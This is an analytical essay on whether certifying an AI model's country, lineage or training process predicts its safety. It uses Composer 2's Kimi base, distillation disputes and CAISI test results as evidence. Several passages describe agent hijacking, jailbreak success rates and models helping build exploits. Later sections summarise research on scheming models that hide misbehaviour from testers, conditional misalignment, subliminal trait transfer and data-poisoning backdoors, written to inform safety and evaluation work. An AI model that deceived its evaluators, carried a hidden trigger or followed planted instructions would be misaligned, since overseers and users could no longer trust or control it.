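# Would certifying where and how AI models were trained improve safety, or become protectionism?

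## What a provenance certificate would say about a model

A provenance certificate for an AI model is a third party's statement that certain facts about the model's origin or training are true. It might cover where a company trained the model, which earlier models it started from, or what data and safety steps it used. Governments and corporate buyers increasingly ask for such facts, especially about Chinese models, which many American companies now use because they are cheap and perform well enough. Supporters hope certificates would help buyers choose safer models. Critics fear protectionism, in which a government favours domestic producers more than its stated aim requires. Sellers of wine, cheese and cloth have used labels of origin for generations, and how those labels have worked is relevant to both views.

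Composer 2, a coding model from the US company Cursor, is a useful test case. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's launch announcement in March 2026 did not mention that the company had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. A developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Cursor has since been open about it, and in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks the team behind it.

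Composer 2 has an American seller, and much of the work behind it is American, but its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, began as those of Moonshot, a Chinese company. It is unclear whether an honest label would call the model American. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Even a company that wanted to disclose everything would have to decide which step in making a model counts as its origin.

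### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active at a time.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer starts with random weights and runs a very large body of text through the model. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. At this stage, a model's origin could mean the country of the developer, the data centre or the text, and these may differ. A firm based in one country can rent chips in another and train on web pages from around the world.

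Pre-training at this scale is expensive, so many companies start with an existing model, called a base model, and train it further. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large mix of data, mostly code. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers to coding tasks. The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, the system scored the attempts, and training adjusted the weights to favor what the better attempts had done. Every weight in the model could change at this stage.

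Cursor's retraining raised Kimi's score from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, the retrained model, Composer 2, scored 73.7 per cent, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up and 73.0 by Moonshot's own account. The retraining therefore changed the model greatly by the first measure but may have barely improved it by the second. Neither test measures safety. The location of the work would also be hard to state on a certificate, because the main training job ran across three regions for graphics chips and four for ordinary processors, while the copies of the model that produced the practice attempts ran in the United States and Europe.

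Distillation, another way for one model to shape the next, means training a new model on an existing model's outputs without using its weights. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and without permission. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports the US developer Anthropic's claim of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Claude Fable 5. Researchers responded that evidence was lacking, as *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports. That dispute concerns Kimi K3, a different model from the one under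 Composer 2. But if a Chinese base model had been distilled in this way, a label tracing an American product back to China would be incomplete, because part of the base model's ability would have come from a model developed in California.

The developer then releases the model, either by selling access to a copy on its own servers or by publishing the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt is called an open-weight model. Users can compress it, merge it with another model or train it further, and they can run it wherever they like. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Where a model runs affects who can get at its users' data, but not what the developers put into the weights. A certificate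 of origin would not record where the model runs.

### Place, lineage and process

A place certificate is a provenance certificate that records either the country where a firm trained a model or the country of the firm itself. The two can differ. Under the second definition, Composer 2 is American because Cursor is. That definition also makes a model's origin depend on who owns the firm. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. If the buyer had been foreign, the certificate might have had to change even though the model's weights were the same.

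On the first reading, someone must decide whether Cursor's training was enough to move the model's origin from China to wherever Cursor's chips were. Customs officials face the same problem with goods made in several countries. The usual American test assigns a product to the last country where it was substantially transformed, meaning turned into an article with a new name, character or use. Composer 2 has a new name and a more specialised use, but its character is harder to judge. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). That figure measures effort, but a buyer worried about safety would want to know how much of the model's behaviour came from Kimi. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) quotes a similar defence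 from the media company Thomson Reuters, whose spokesperson described its version of Qwen as "substantially retrained".

A lineage certificate would list the earlier models that supplied a model's weights or the outputs it was trained on. For Composer 2 the main entry would be Kimi K2.5, regardless of who owns Cursor or how long Cursor trains. Deciding what counts as descent is harder. The networking and security company Cisco, which has published its own definition, writes that the industry has no consistent answer. Under Cisco's rules, two models are related if one began from the other's trained weights, learned from the other by distillation, or is a copy or mechanical conversion of it, or if any chain of such links joins them. A shared design, shared training data or similar test scores do not count. Cisco treats Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA as unrelated because their developers trained each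 from scratch, even though the two have the same architecture.

Composer 2 is clearly a descendant of Kimi K2.5 on this definition. Because descent carries through each link, it would also descend from any model that Moonshot had distilled into K2.5. Cisco describes provenance as a matter of weights, yet it includes distillation, in which no weights change hands, and it concedes that training on synthetic data blurs the line between learning from another model and original training. A certifier would need a threshold to decide, for example, whether a model descends from another developer's chatbot if one per cent of its training text came from that chatbot. In doubtful cases Cisco labels two models independent, arguing that a false accusation does immediate harm while other checks can catch a missed link. That default is sensible for a licensing dispute but less suitable for a safety certificate,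 because a model may inherit a defect through the missed link.

A process certificate covers the data, methods and safety steps used in training, whatever the country. The Cursor Research Team voluntarily reports that it controlled the practice environments' access to the internet, watched for unexpected behaviour during reinforcement learning and added rewards to correct some of what it saw. A certifier could turn such claims into a standard and check them. But Cursor can vouch only for its own stages of the training. Certifying the whole process behind Composer 2 would require Moonshot's cooperation, because Moonshot did the pre-training. Without that cooperation, the certificate would have to be marked as covering only the later stages.

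All three differ from a safety evaluation, in which testers give the finished model questions and tasks and record what it does. A provenance certifier examines the model's history and need not run it. A model with a spotless history could still fail the tests, and testers could pass a model whose history nobody can reconstruct. Provenance certificates also differ from the labels and watermarks that identify pictures, recordings or text as AI-generated. People often call those "provenance" too, but they concern a model's output, and even an accurate label doesn't show how the model was trained.

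### Geographical indications and certification marks

Two existing legal instruments resemble these certificates. One is the geographical indication (GI), a protected name, such as Champagne, for a product from a particular place. Under Article 22.1 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the name must identify a good as coming from a member's territory or from a region or locality in it. Some quality, reputation or other characteristic of the good must also be "essentially attributable to its geographical origin".

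The "or" in that second condition means that reputation alone can be enough, so a GI does not require proof that the place makes the product better, let alone safer. A country's name on an AI model could in principle have a strong reputation without any measurable difference in the weights. The article also refers to goods, and a model that customers reach only through the internet looks more like a service.

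A certification mark is a trademark whose owner lets others use it if their goods or services meet a published standard. Sedfaoui, a legal commentator, gives the example of the Woolmark, which certifies that a product is all new wool and has passed quality tests. The Woolmark resembles a process certificate. The Orb mark on Harris Tweed covers both method and place, since islanders must have woven the cloth by hand, at home, in the Outer Hebrides.

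The US Lanham Act lets a certification mark certify "regional or other origin" as well as material, mode of manufacture, quality, accuracy and other characteristics, and Idaho's potato growers have long relied on such a mark. Article 83 of the EU's trademark regulation, Regulation 2017/1001, has a similar list, but "with the exception of geographical origin". A body that wanted to certify models as "trained in Europe" therefore could not get an EU certification mark. It would have to use a geographical indication (GI), a collective mark for the members of an association, or the national law of a member state that allows certification of origin. A mark for how a model was trained faces no such obstacle. A mark for a model's lineage might, depending on what it certifies. "Base model disclosed and verified" seems safe, but "no Chinese base model" comes close to certifying geographical origin.

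Both systems also try to keep the certifier out of the market it judges. Under Article 83, the owner of an EU certification mark may not carry on a business that supplies goods or services of the kind certified. In the United States, anyone harmed by a mark can seek its cancellation if the owner produces or markets goods or services to which the mark applies. The European rule is broader, because a company that sells AI models could not own an EU certification mark for AI models, while in the United States it might own one if it kept the mark off its own products. American law adds a duty that matters for foreign developers, because an owner can also lose the mark by discriminating against an applicant who meets the standard. Under both systems, the firm that wants the certificate can still pay the body that issues it, as is usual.

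### When a label is a credible signal

Buyers can judge some qualities of a product before they buy it and others after they have used it. Credence qualities are those they cannot judge even after use. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973 and used repairs as an example. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

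Much of a model's safety is hard to judge even after long use. A programmer who uses Composer 2 soon sees whether its code works. But years of good service would not show whether the model would insert a security flaw when a rare phrase appeared in a request, because a model with that hidden trigger could serve just as well as a sound one. Other safety properties are easier to check. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks. The case for provenance is strongest for properties that are hard to test. The House Homeland Security Committee makes this case about Chinese models, having found that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

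A seller's own assurance does little for a credence quality, since careless developers can give the same assurance for nothing. A certificate is more credible if it is cheap for safe developers to obtain and expensive for unsafe ones. The logic comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education as a signal to employers. Let the premium be the extra amount that buyers pay for a model they believe to be safe. The certificate separates safe developers from unsafe ones when

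cost to a safe developer < premium < cost to an unsafe developer.

Suppose certification costs a safe developer 2 and an unsafe one 8, and certified models earn a premium of 5. The safe developer gains 5 − 2 = 3 by certifying, while the unsafe developer would lose 8 − 5 = 3 and so doesn't certify. Buyers can then correctly infer that a certified model is safe.

An unsafe developer might pay the same fee of 2 and fake its records, but the risk of exposure raises its expected cost. If exposure would cost it 30 in lost sales and penalties, and auditors catch one cheat in five, the expected cost of cheating is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8. If auditors caught only one in ten, the cost would fall to 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5, exactly the premium, and any weaker audit would make cheating profitable. A scheme therefore has to create the gap between 2 and 8 through inspection and punishment.

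The unsafe developer could also become safe. If the missing safety work cost less than 3, the developer would do it, pay the fee of 2 and still be better off. Certification improves safety when developers respond this way. Otherwise, it only distinguishes developers who were already safe from those who were not, although that helps buyers too.

Now suppose a place certificate costs 2 for both developers, because proving where its offices and data centres are is no harder for a careless domestic firm than for a careful one. With a premium of 5, each gains 3 by certifying, so both certify and buyers cannot tell them apart. The premium would soon fall once buyers noticed this. If half of the certified models were safe, it would fall to 2.5, but both developers would still pay 2 for a certificate that did not distinguish them, as long as buyers assumed that any model without one was unsafe.

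Such a certificate separates domestic firms from foreign ones, which cannot obtain it however much they spend. Buyers would learn something about safety from it only if domestic models were safer as a group. If they are not, the foreign firms lose sales and buyers gain no protection. Lineage certificates raise a milder version of the same issue. A company that builds on Kimi cannot honestly certify that it used another base, and whether this should worry a buyer depends on what the company's model inherits from Kimi.

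### The case for certification in six premises

The argument that provenance certificates would make AI safer depends on six premises, and a scheme can satisfy most of them but fail on one.

1. Provenance predicts safety. A model's country or its training history must carry information about harm that a buyer could not get more cheaply by testing the finished model. Country and training history need separate evidence, since Composer 2 would score differently on each.

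2. Outsiders can check provenance. A proxy server and a careless identifier exposed Composer 2's base, and a certifier cannot count on such luck. It needs methods that work on a developer who would rather conceal the facts, such as fingerprinting, which infers a model's relatives from its weights or behaviour, and it needs them at a price that developers will pay.

3. Certifiers stay honest. The developer usually pays for the certificate, and a lenient certifier may win more business than a strict one. In the example above, a fall in the detection rate from one in five to one in ten was enough to destroy the signal.

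4. Labels change behaviour. Buyers have to notice the certificate, understand it and pay more for it or refuse to buy without it. Developers then have to respond by training safer models, when they might find it cheaper to improve their paperwork or simply raise the price of models that were safe already.

5. Incumbents do not write the rules. Large developers have the expertise that a standard-setter needs, and they also have an interest in requirements that they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford. Economists call it capture when the firms that profit from a scheme control its rules.

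6. Foreign models get fair treatment. A foreign developer that does the same safety work as a domestic one must be able to earn the same certificate on the same terms. Otherwise the premium goes to nationality, and a careful developer in the wrong country has no more reason to apply than a careless one.

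## Does the country of origin predict how safe a model is?

The first premise of certifying a model's origin is that buyers can learn something about its safety from its country that they could not learn more cheaply by testing the model. Winegrowers have long made a similar claim about terroir, the soil, slope and climate that they credit for a wine's quality, and economists have tested it.

### Land, name and technique in wine

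Cross, Plantinga and Stavins (2011), in *What Is the Value of Terroir?*, studied vineyard sales in Oregon's Willamette Valley. They used hedonic analysis, which breaks a sale price down into what buyers pay for each feature of a property. In simplified form,

vineyard price = value of the site + value of the appellation + everything else.

An appellation is an official name for a wine-growing area. The Willamette Valley contains six small ones, such as Dundee Hills and Ribbon Ridge. Cross and colleagues found that a vineyard's appellation had a strong effect on its price, but its slope, the direction it faces, its elevation and its soil type did not. If buyers were paying for the land itself, vineyards with the same soil and slope would sell for similar prices on both sides of an appellation's boundary.

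The buyers may still have been sensible. *Terroir in the New World*, a later study of California by Cross, Plantinga and Stavins, explains that a grower may pay extra for land in a prestigious appellation because drinkers will pay extra for the name. *The Value of Terroir*, a longer version of their Oregon paper, suggests that drinkers cannot discern differences in quality between the areas. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because a vineyard's price measures the quality of its wine only indirectly, and the appellation could stand in for something the researchers did not measure, such as shelter from the wind.

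In *Natural Endowments, Production Technologies and the Quality of Wines in Bordeaux* (2008), the economists Olivier Gergaud and Victor Ginsburgh measured quality more directly, using experts' ratings and auction prices. They compared the land of about 100 vineyards in the Haut-Médoc district, including its soil and exposure, and the growers' techniques, from the choice of grape varieties to picking and bottling. Technique affected quality, but the effect of the land was negligible.

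The name explained prices in Oregon, and technique explained quality in Bordeaux. If AI is similar, buyers should learn more about safety from a certificate of how a model was trained than from one of where it was trained. But both studies compared neighbouring vineyards, so they cannot show that a vineyard in Norway would match one in Bordeaux. Place might matter for AI as climate does for wine, through conditions that all the developers in a country share, most obviously the law.

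### What tests of Chinese models have found

Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* included a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads as it works. In the evaluation's examples, a hijacked agent might send out the user's sensitive data or run malicious code. The evaluation found that agents running on R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that resisted best, followed such instructions about 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models.

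CAISI also tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives response rates of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models on requests involving subjects such as phishing and malware.

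Less than a year later, a model from another Chinese company did much better. Z.ai, a Beijing firm formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in a simulated office, with four malicious tasks and attacks delivered through emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of task and delivery method, the testers picked the strongest of 31 public attacks, and none ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

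GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it refused most of them both times. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

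The newest Chinese models have done no better at refusing to help with hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

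The extra two weeks do not seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs independent support. Tests by Irregular, a private company, provide a little. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 hacking scenarios and completed three at least once.

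Censorship is where I would expect country to matter most, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. But the country of origin is only a rough guide to how often a model will do this. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 per cent when they were in English. Censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that uses the model to write code in English would see little of it.

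### Differences between countries and within them

On average, the Chinese models in these tests had weaker safeguards than the American ones. The more widely models from the same country vary, the less a buyer can infer about a particular model from the average. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, illustrates this with a small set of hijacking scores from May 2026.

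| Model | Developer's country | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | United States | 34% |
| GLM-5 | China | 50% |

The American models look safer as a group, averaging about 21 per cent against 31 per cent for the Chinese ones, but scores range over 34 points among the American models and 38 among the Chinese. Country accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance in the table. Five models and one kind of attack are too few to support a general estimate. Still, a buyer who chose by country could have rejected Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, in favour of an American model that was almost three times as easy to hijack.

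A single label would also have to cover many companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a report that presents Chinese AI as a serious threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The averages can go out of date quickly too. In September 2025 a buyer could reasonably have taken DeepSeek's results as a warning about Chinese agents in general, but by July 2026 that warning would have been misleading about GLM-5.2.

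Some of the gap between countries may be a gap between open and closed models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards their developers normally use, which can include separate classifiers for dangerous subjects. It tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, because a company that hosts the weights itself would get them that way. This is a fair comparison of what buyers receive, but isolating the effect of country would require comparing open Chinese models with open American ones. The 2025 evaluation included one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the results suggest that openness does not explain all of the earlier gap.

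CAISI learned all this by running the finished models. A buyer who has the results for GLM-5.2 learns nothing more about these points from knowing that Z.ai is in Beijing. The country of origin is useful mainly when nobody has tested a model, or for predicting properties that tests miss.

### A tester with a national mandate

CAISI has a stake in the comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

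CAISI's job is to compare American systems with those of adversaries. A mandate like this can influence which models a body tests and which findings it puts first, even when every figure is correct. It also means that CAISI's results provide little evidence about whether a French or Korean model would be safer than an American or an adversary's model.

On the other hand, CAISI publishes results that do not suit its government. It reported GLM-5.2's perfect record against public hijacking attacks. CAISI (2026) also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look worst. The evaluation covered capability and cost, and put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. That lag does not measure safety, because a less capable model may be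 easier to hijack but also less useful to a criminal.

AISI, the British institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability. This supports CAISI's measurements of capability more than its comparisons of safeguards. China has its own testing programme, run by a research academy called CAICT. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. If CAISI and CAICT agreed about a model, their finding would be more convincing than either body's alone.

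### American models with Chinese weights

So far the comparison has assigned each model the nationality of its developer, but a developer may build on a model from another country. According to its own documentation, the American chipmaker Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from weights it trained itself. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used these records to test whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it.

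The researchers, from Cisco and a company called VAIL, used two kinds of fingerprinting. Cisco's method compares weights, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model they found its nearest neighbours, meaning the models most similar to it: the closest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the closest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then calculated

enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours ÷ Qwen's share of the catalogue.

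An enrichment of 1 means that Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as chance predicts. For Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, Cisco's method gave an enrichment of 1.74 (20.9 ÷ 12.0) and VAIL's gave 1.89 (28.1 ÷ 14.9). For all Nemotron models, the figures were 1.27 and 1.46. The 1.27 is weak evidence because its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.56, includes 1.

The differences within the Nemotron family are more persuasive.

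| Documented base of the Nemotron model | Qwen's share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen's share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that Nvidia's records predict. Chang and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this by shuffling the models among the groups at random 100,000 times. An ordering at least as strong came up once with VAIL's scores and never with Cisco's.

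In the middle row, Nvidia's own models are somewhat closer to Qwen in behaviour than chance would predict, but not in weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this pattern. However, the study did not test that explanation, and the two catalogues differ.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not prove descent, and their study did not examine where training data came from or whether any deployment was secure. Both companies also make fingerprinting tools, so they benefit if buyers think country labels are inadequate. But Nvidia's documentation shows, independently of the fingerprints, that 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue began as Qwen weights. If Chinese weights carry a risk, certifying all 46 models as American would hide it in more than half of them.

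### Models that learned from another country's models

Distillation makes a model's nationality even harder to assign. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about distillation in September 2026. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from versions of the American models Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

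If the agencies are right about Alibaba, abilities from an American chatbot could have passed into Qwen and then returned to the United States in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. A certificate of origin would have to list one country, and any choice would leave out a step that might matter.

Training a Chinese model on an American model's answers would not make it as safe as the American model. A developer that wants better coding ability will mostly request code, so the answers will contain few refusals of harmful requests. Any classifiers that the American company runs alongside its model stay on the company's servers. GLM-5.3 could therefore have learned hacking skills from American models and still lack their safeguards.

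This gives some support to labelling a model by its last developer's country, since that developer decides whether to train the model to refuse harmful requests and what to release. But each company makes those decisions itself, so the label would be more informative if it named the company, such as Z.ai or Moonshot, and buyers usually know that already.

### Which government can compel the developer

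The best argument for place certificates is legal. Cisco criticises country labels but accepts that they can show which developer is accountable and which jurisdiction applies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. If a Chinese company hosts a model, the authorities could order the company to hand over customers' prompts or to alter the model in its next update. Testing the current version would not reveal a future order, so knowing the country adds information that is missing from an evaluation.

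The United States has power over its developers too. In June 2026, government action took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline after a dispute over a jailbreak. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours, and the government let it restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 approved American organisations about two weeks later. A hospital in Brazil that relied on either model would have had good reason to care that Anthropic is American. A supplier's country shows which government has power over it, but how dangerous that power is depends on who the buyer is and what they use the model for.

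Much of this argument does not apply when a buyer runs open weights on its own machines. The developer receives no prompts unless the buyer's software sends them. The developer also cannot change the buyer's copy or switch it off, even under a court order. The buyer may still depend on the developer for future versions, but it can test each one before installing it.

The remaining possibility is that a government influenced the weights before their release, for instance by ordering the developer to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors, but its GLM-5.2 assessment has no test for them. Country of origin would matter if tests missed most backdoors. Suppose that 1 in 100 models from country A contains a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from country B, and that a test catches only a fifth of backdoors. A model that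 passes the test still has about a 0.8 per cent chance of containing one if it comes from A, and 0.08 per cent if it comes from B. With a test that catches 99 per cent, the chances fall to about 0.01 and 0.001 per cent, and most buyers could ignore the difference.

A model's country of origin is therefore most useful for judging the risk of a backdoor when tests for backdoors are poor. But nobody has measured how often models from different countries contain backdoors, so a buyer who relies on the label is guessing how governments behave. That guess may be reasonable for a defence ministry choosing software for a weapons system, but it is a weaker basis for a general safety certificate, especially since an American product can contain Chinese weights.

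A certificate of origin also does not protect people from misuse. CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals, whatever safeguards the developer trained into it. A criminal who wants to use GLM-5.3 for hacking can download it whether or not it has a certificate, and could do the same with an open-weight model from California.

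## Does the training history predict how safe a model is?

A country label is a weak guide to safety because each developer in a country makes its own decisions. A model's training history is closer to the cause of its behaviour. Lineage and process certificates would each record part of that history, and each is worth having if what it records helps predict harm that a test of the finished model would miss.

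### What a test of the finished model can miss

The strongest argument for looking at a model's training history concerns models that behave well only while someone is watching. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, calls this scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass every test of the finished model only if it chooses when to misbehave carefully enough that it never visibly does so under effective oversight, and if researchers understand its reasoning too poorly to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

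A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier version did not. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from halfway through might have schemed more clumsily or written down its plans more openly, so an assessor who tested it could catch scheming that the final model hides.

How a developer fixed problems during training matters too. Suppose a developer notices a model reasoning about how to fool its grader, and responds by training it on more innocent-looking reasoning. After many such fixes the model looks honest, but it may only have stopped writing the suspicious reasoning down. A test of the finished model may give the same result either way. A log of the fixes would at least help an assessor judge how much to trust that result.

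Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so nobody knows exactly what an assessor should look for, or how many repairs are too many. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the answer. A certifier would need a published standard for them, and nobody could write one yet.

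Experiments support a more modest version of the argument. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers can try to suppress this by mixing in ordinary data, or by training the model further on helpful and harmless answers. They can also add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will misbehave only when it is given that instruction. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, all three methods suppress the misalignment on the standard evaluation, but it returns when prompts resemble the original training. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Conditional misalignment*.

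A tester who had the training records could write test prompts that resembled the bad examples, while one who knew nothing about the training would have to find the right prompts by chance. A buyer who has only a certificate stating that the records exist, or that someone has read them, can't use the records to write such prompts.

### Traits that pass between related models

A model trained from another's weights starts with everything those weights contain. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only answers made up entirely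 of numbers in the right format. They then train a second copy, the student, on those lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. Sometimes the student answers "cat" far more often than before, although the lists never mention cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student must start from the same weights, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) restates this condition. If it holds generally, lineage certificates would be useful, because a record of which model wrote the number lists and which base the two models share would warn people of a risk they couldn't find by inspecting the lists.

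Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + (α / r) × B × A.

B and A are long, thin tables of numbers, r is their width (the rank), and α controls the size of the correction. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries, but at rank 8 the developer trains only 2 × 4,000 × 8 = 64,000 numbers. Nief and colleagues varied the rank for several animals, using the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and 10,000 lists for each dataset. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figures were as follows.

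| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the prompt matched the training prompt, and in 12.9 per cent with no prompt. The researchers saw the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. They could not explain Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

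Two models can share a base without passing on a trait, and a trait may also pass between models with different bases. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning into a data-poisoning attack and reports that it works whichever model produced the data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. A certifier therefore shouldn't treat different bases as proof that a trait could not have passed between two models. The evidence supports recording which models generated a model's training data, as Cisco's definition of descent would require for distillation, and using that record to decide what to test.

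### A few hundred documents among millions

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker might use it to create a backdoor, which ordinary evaluations can miss. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where strangers can edit it.

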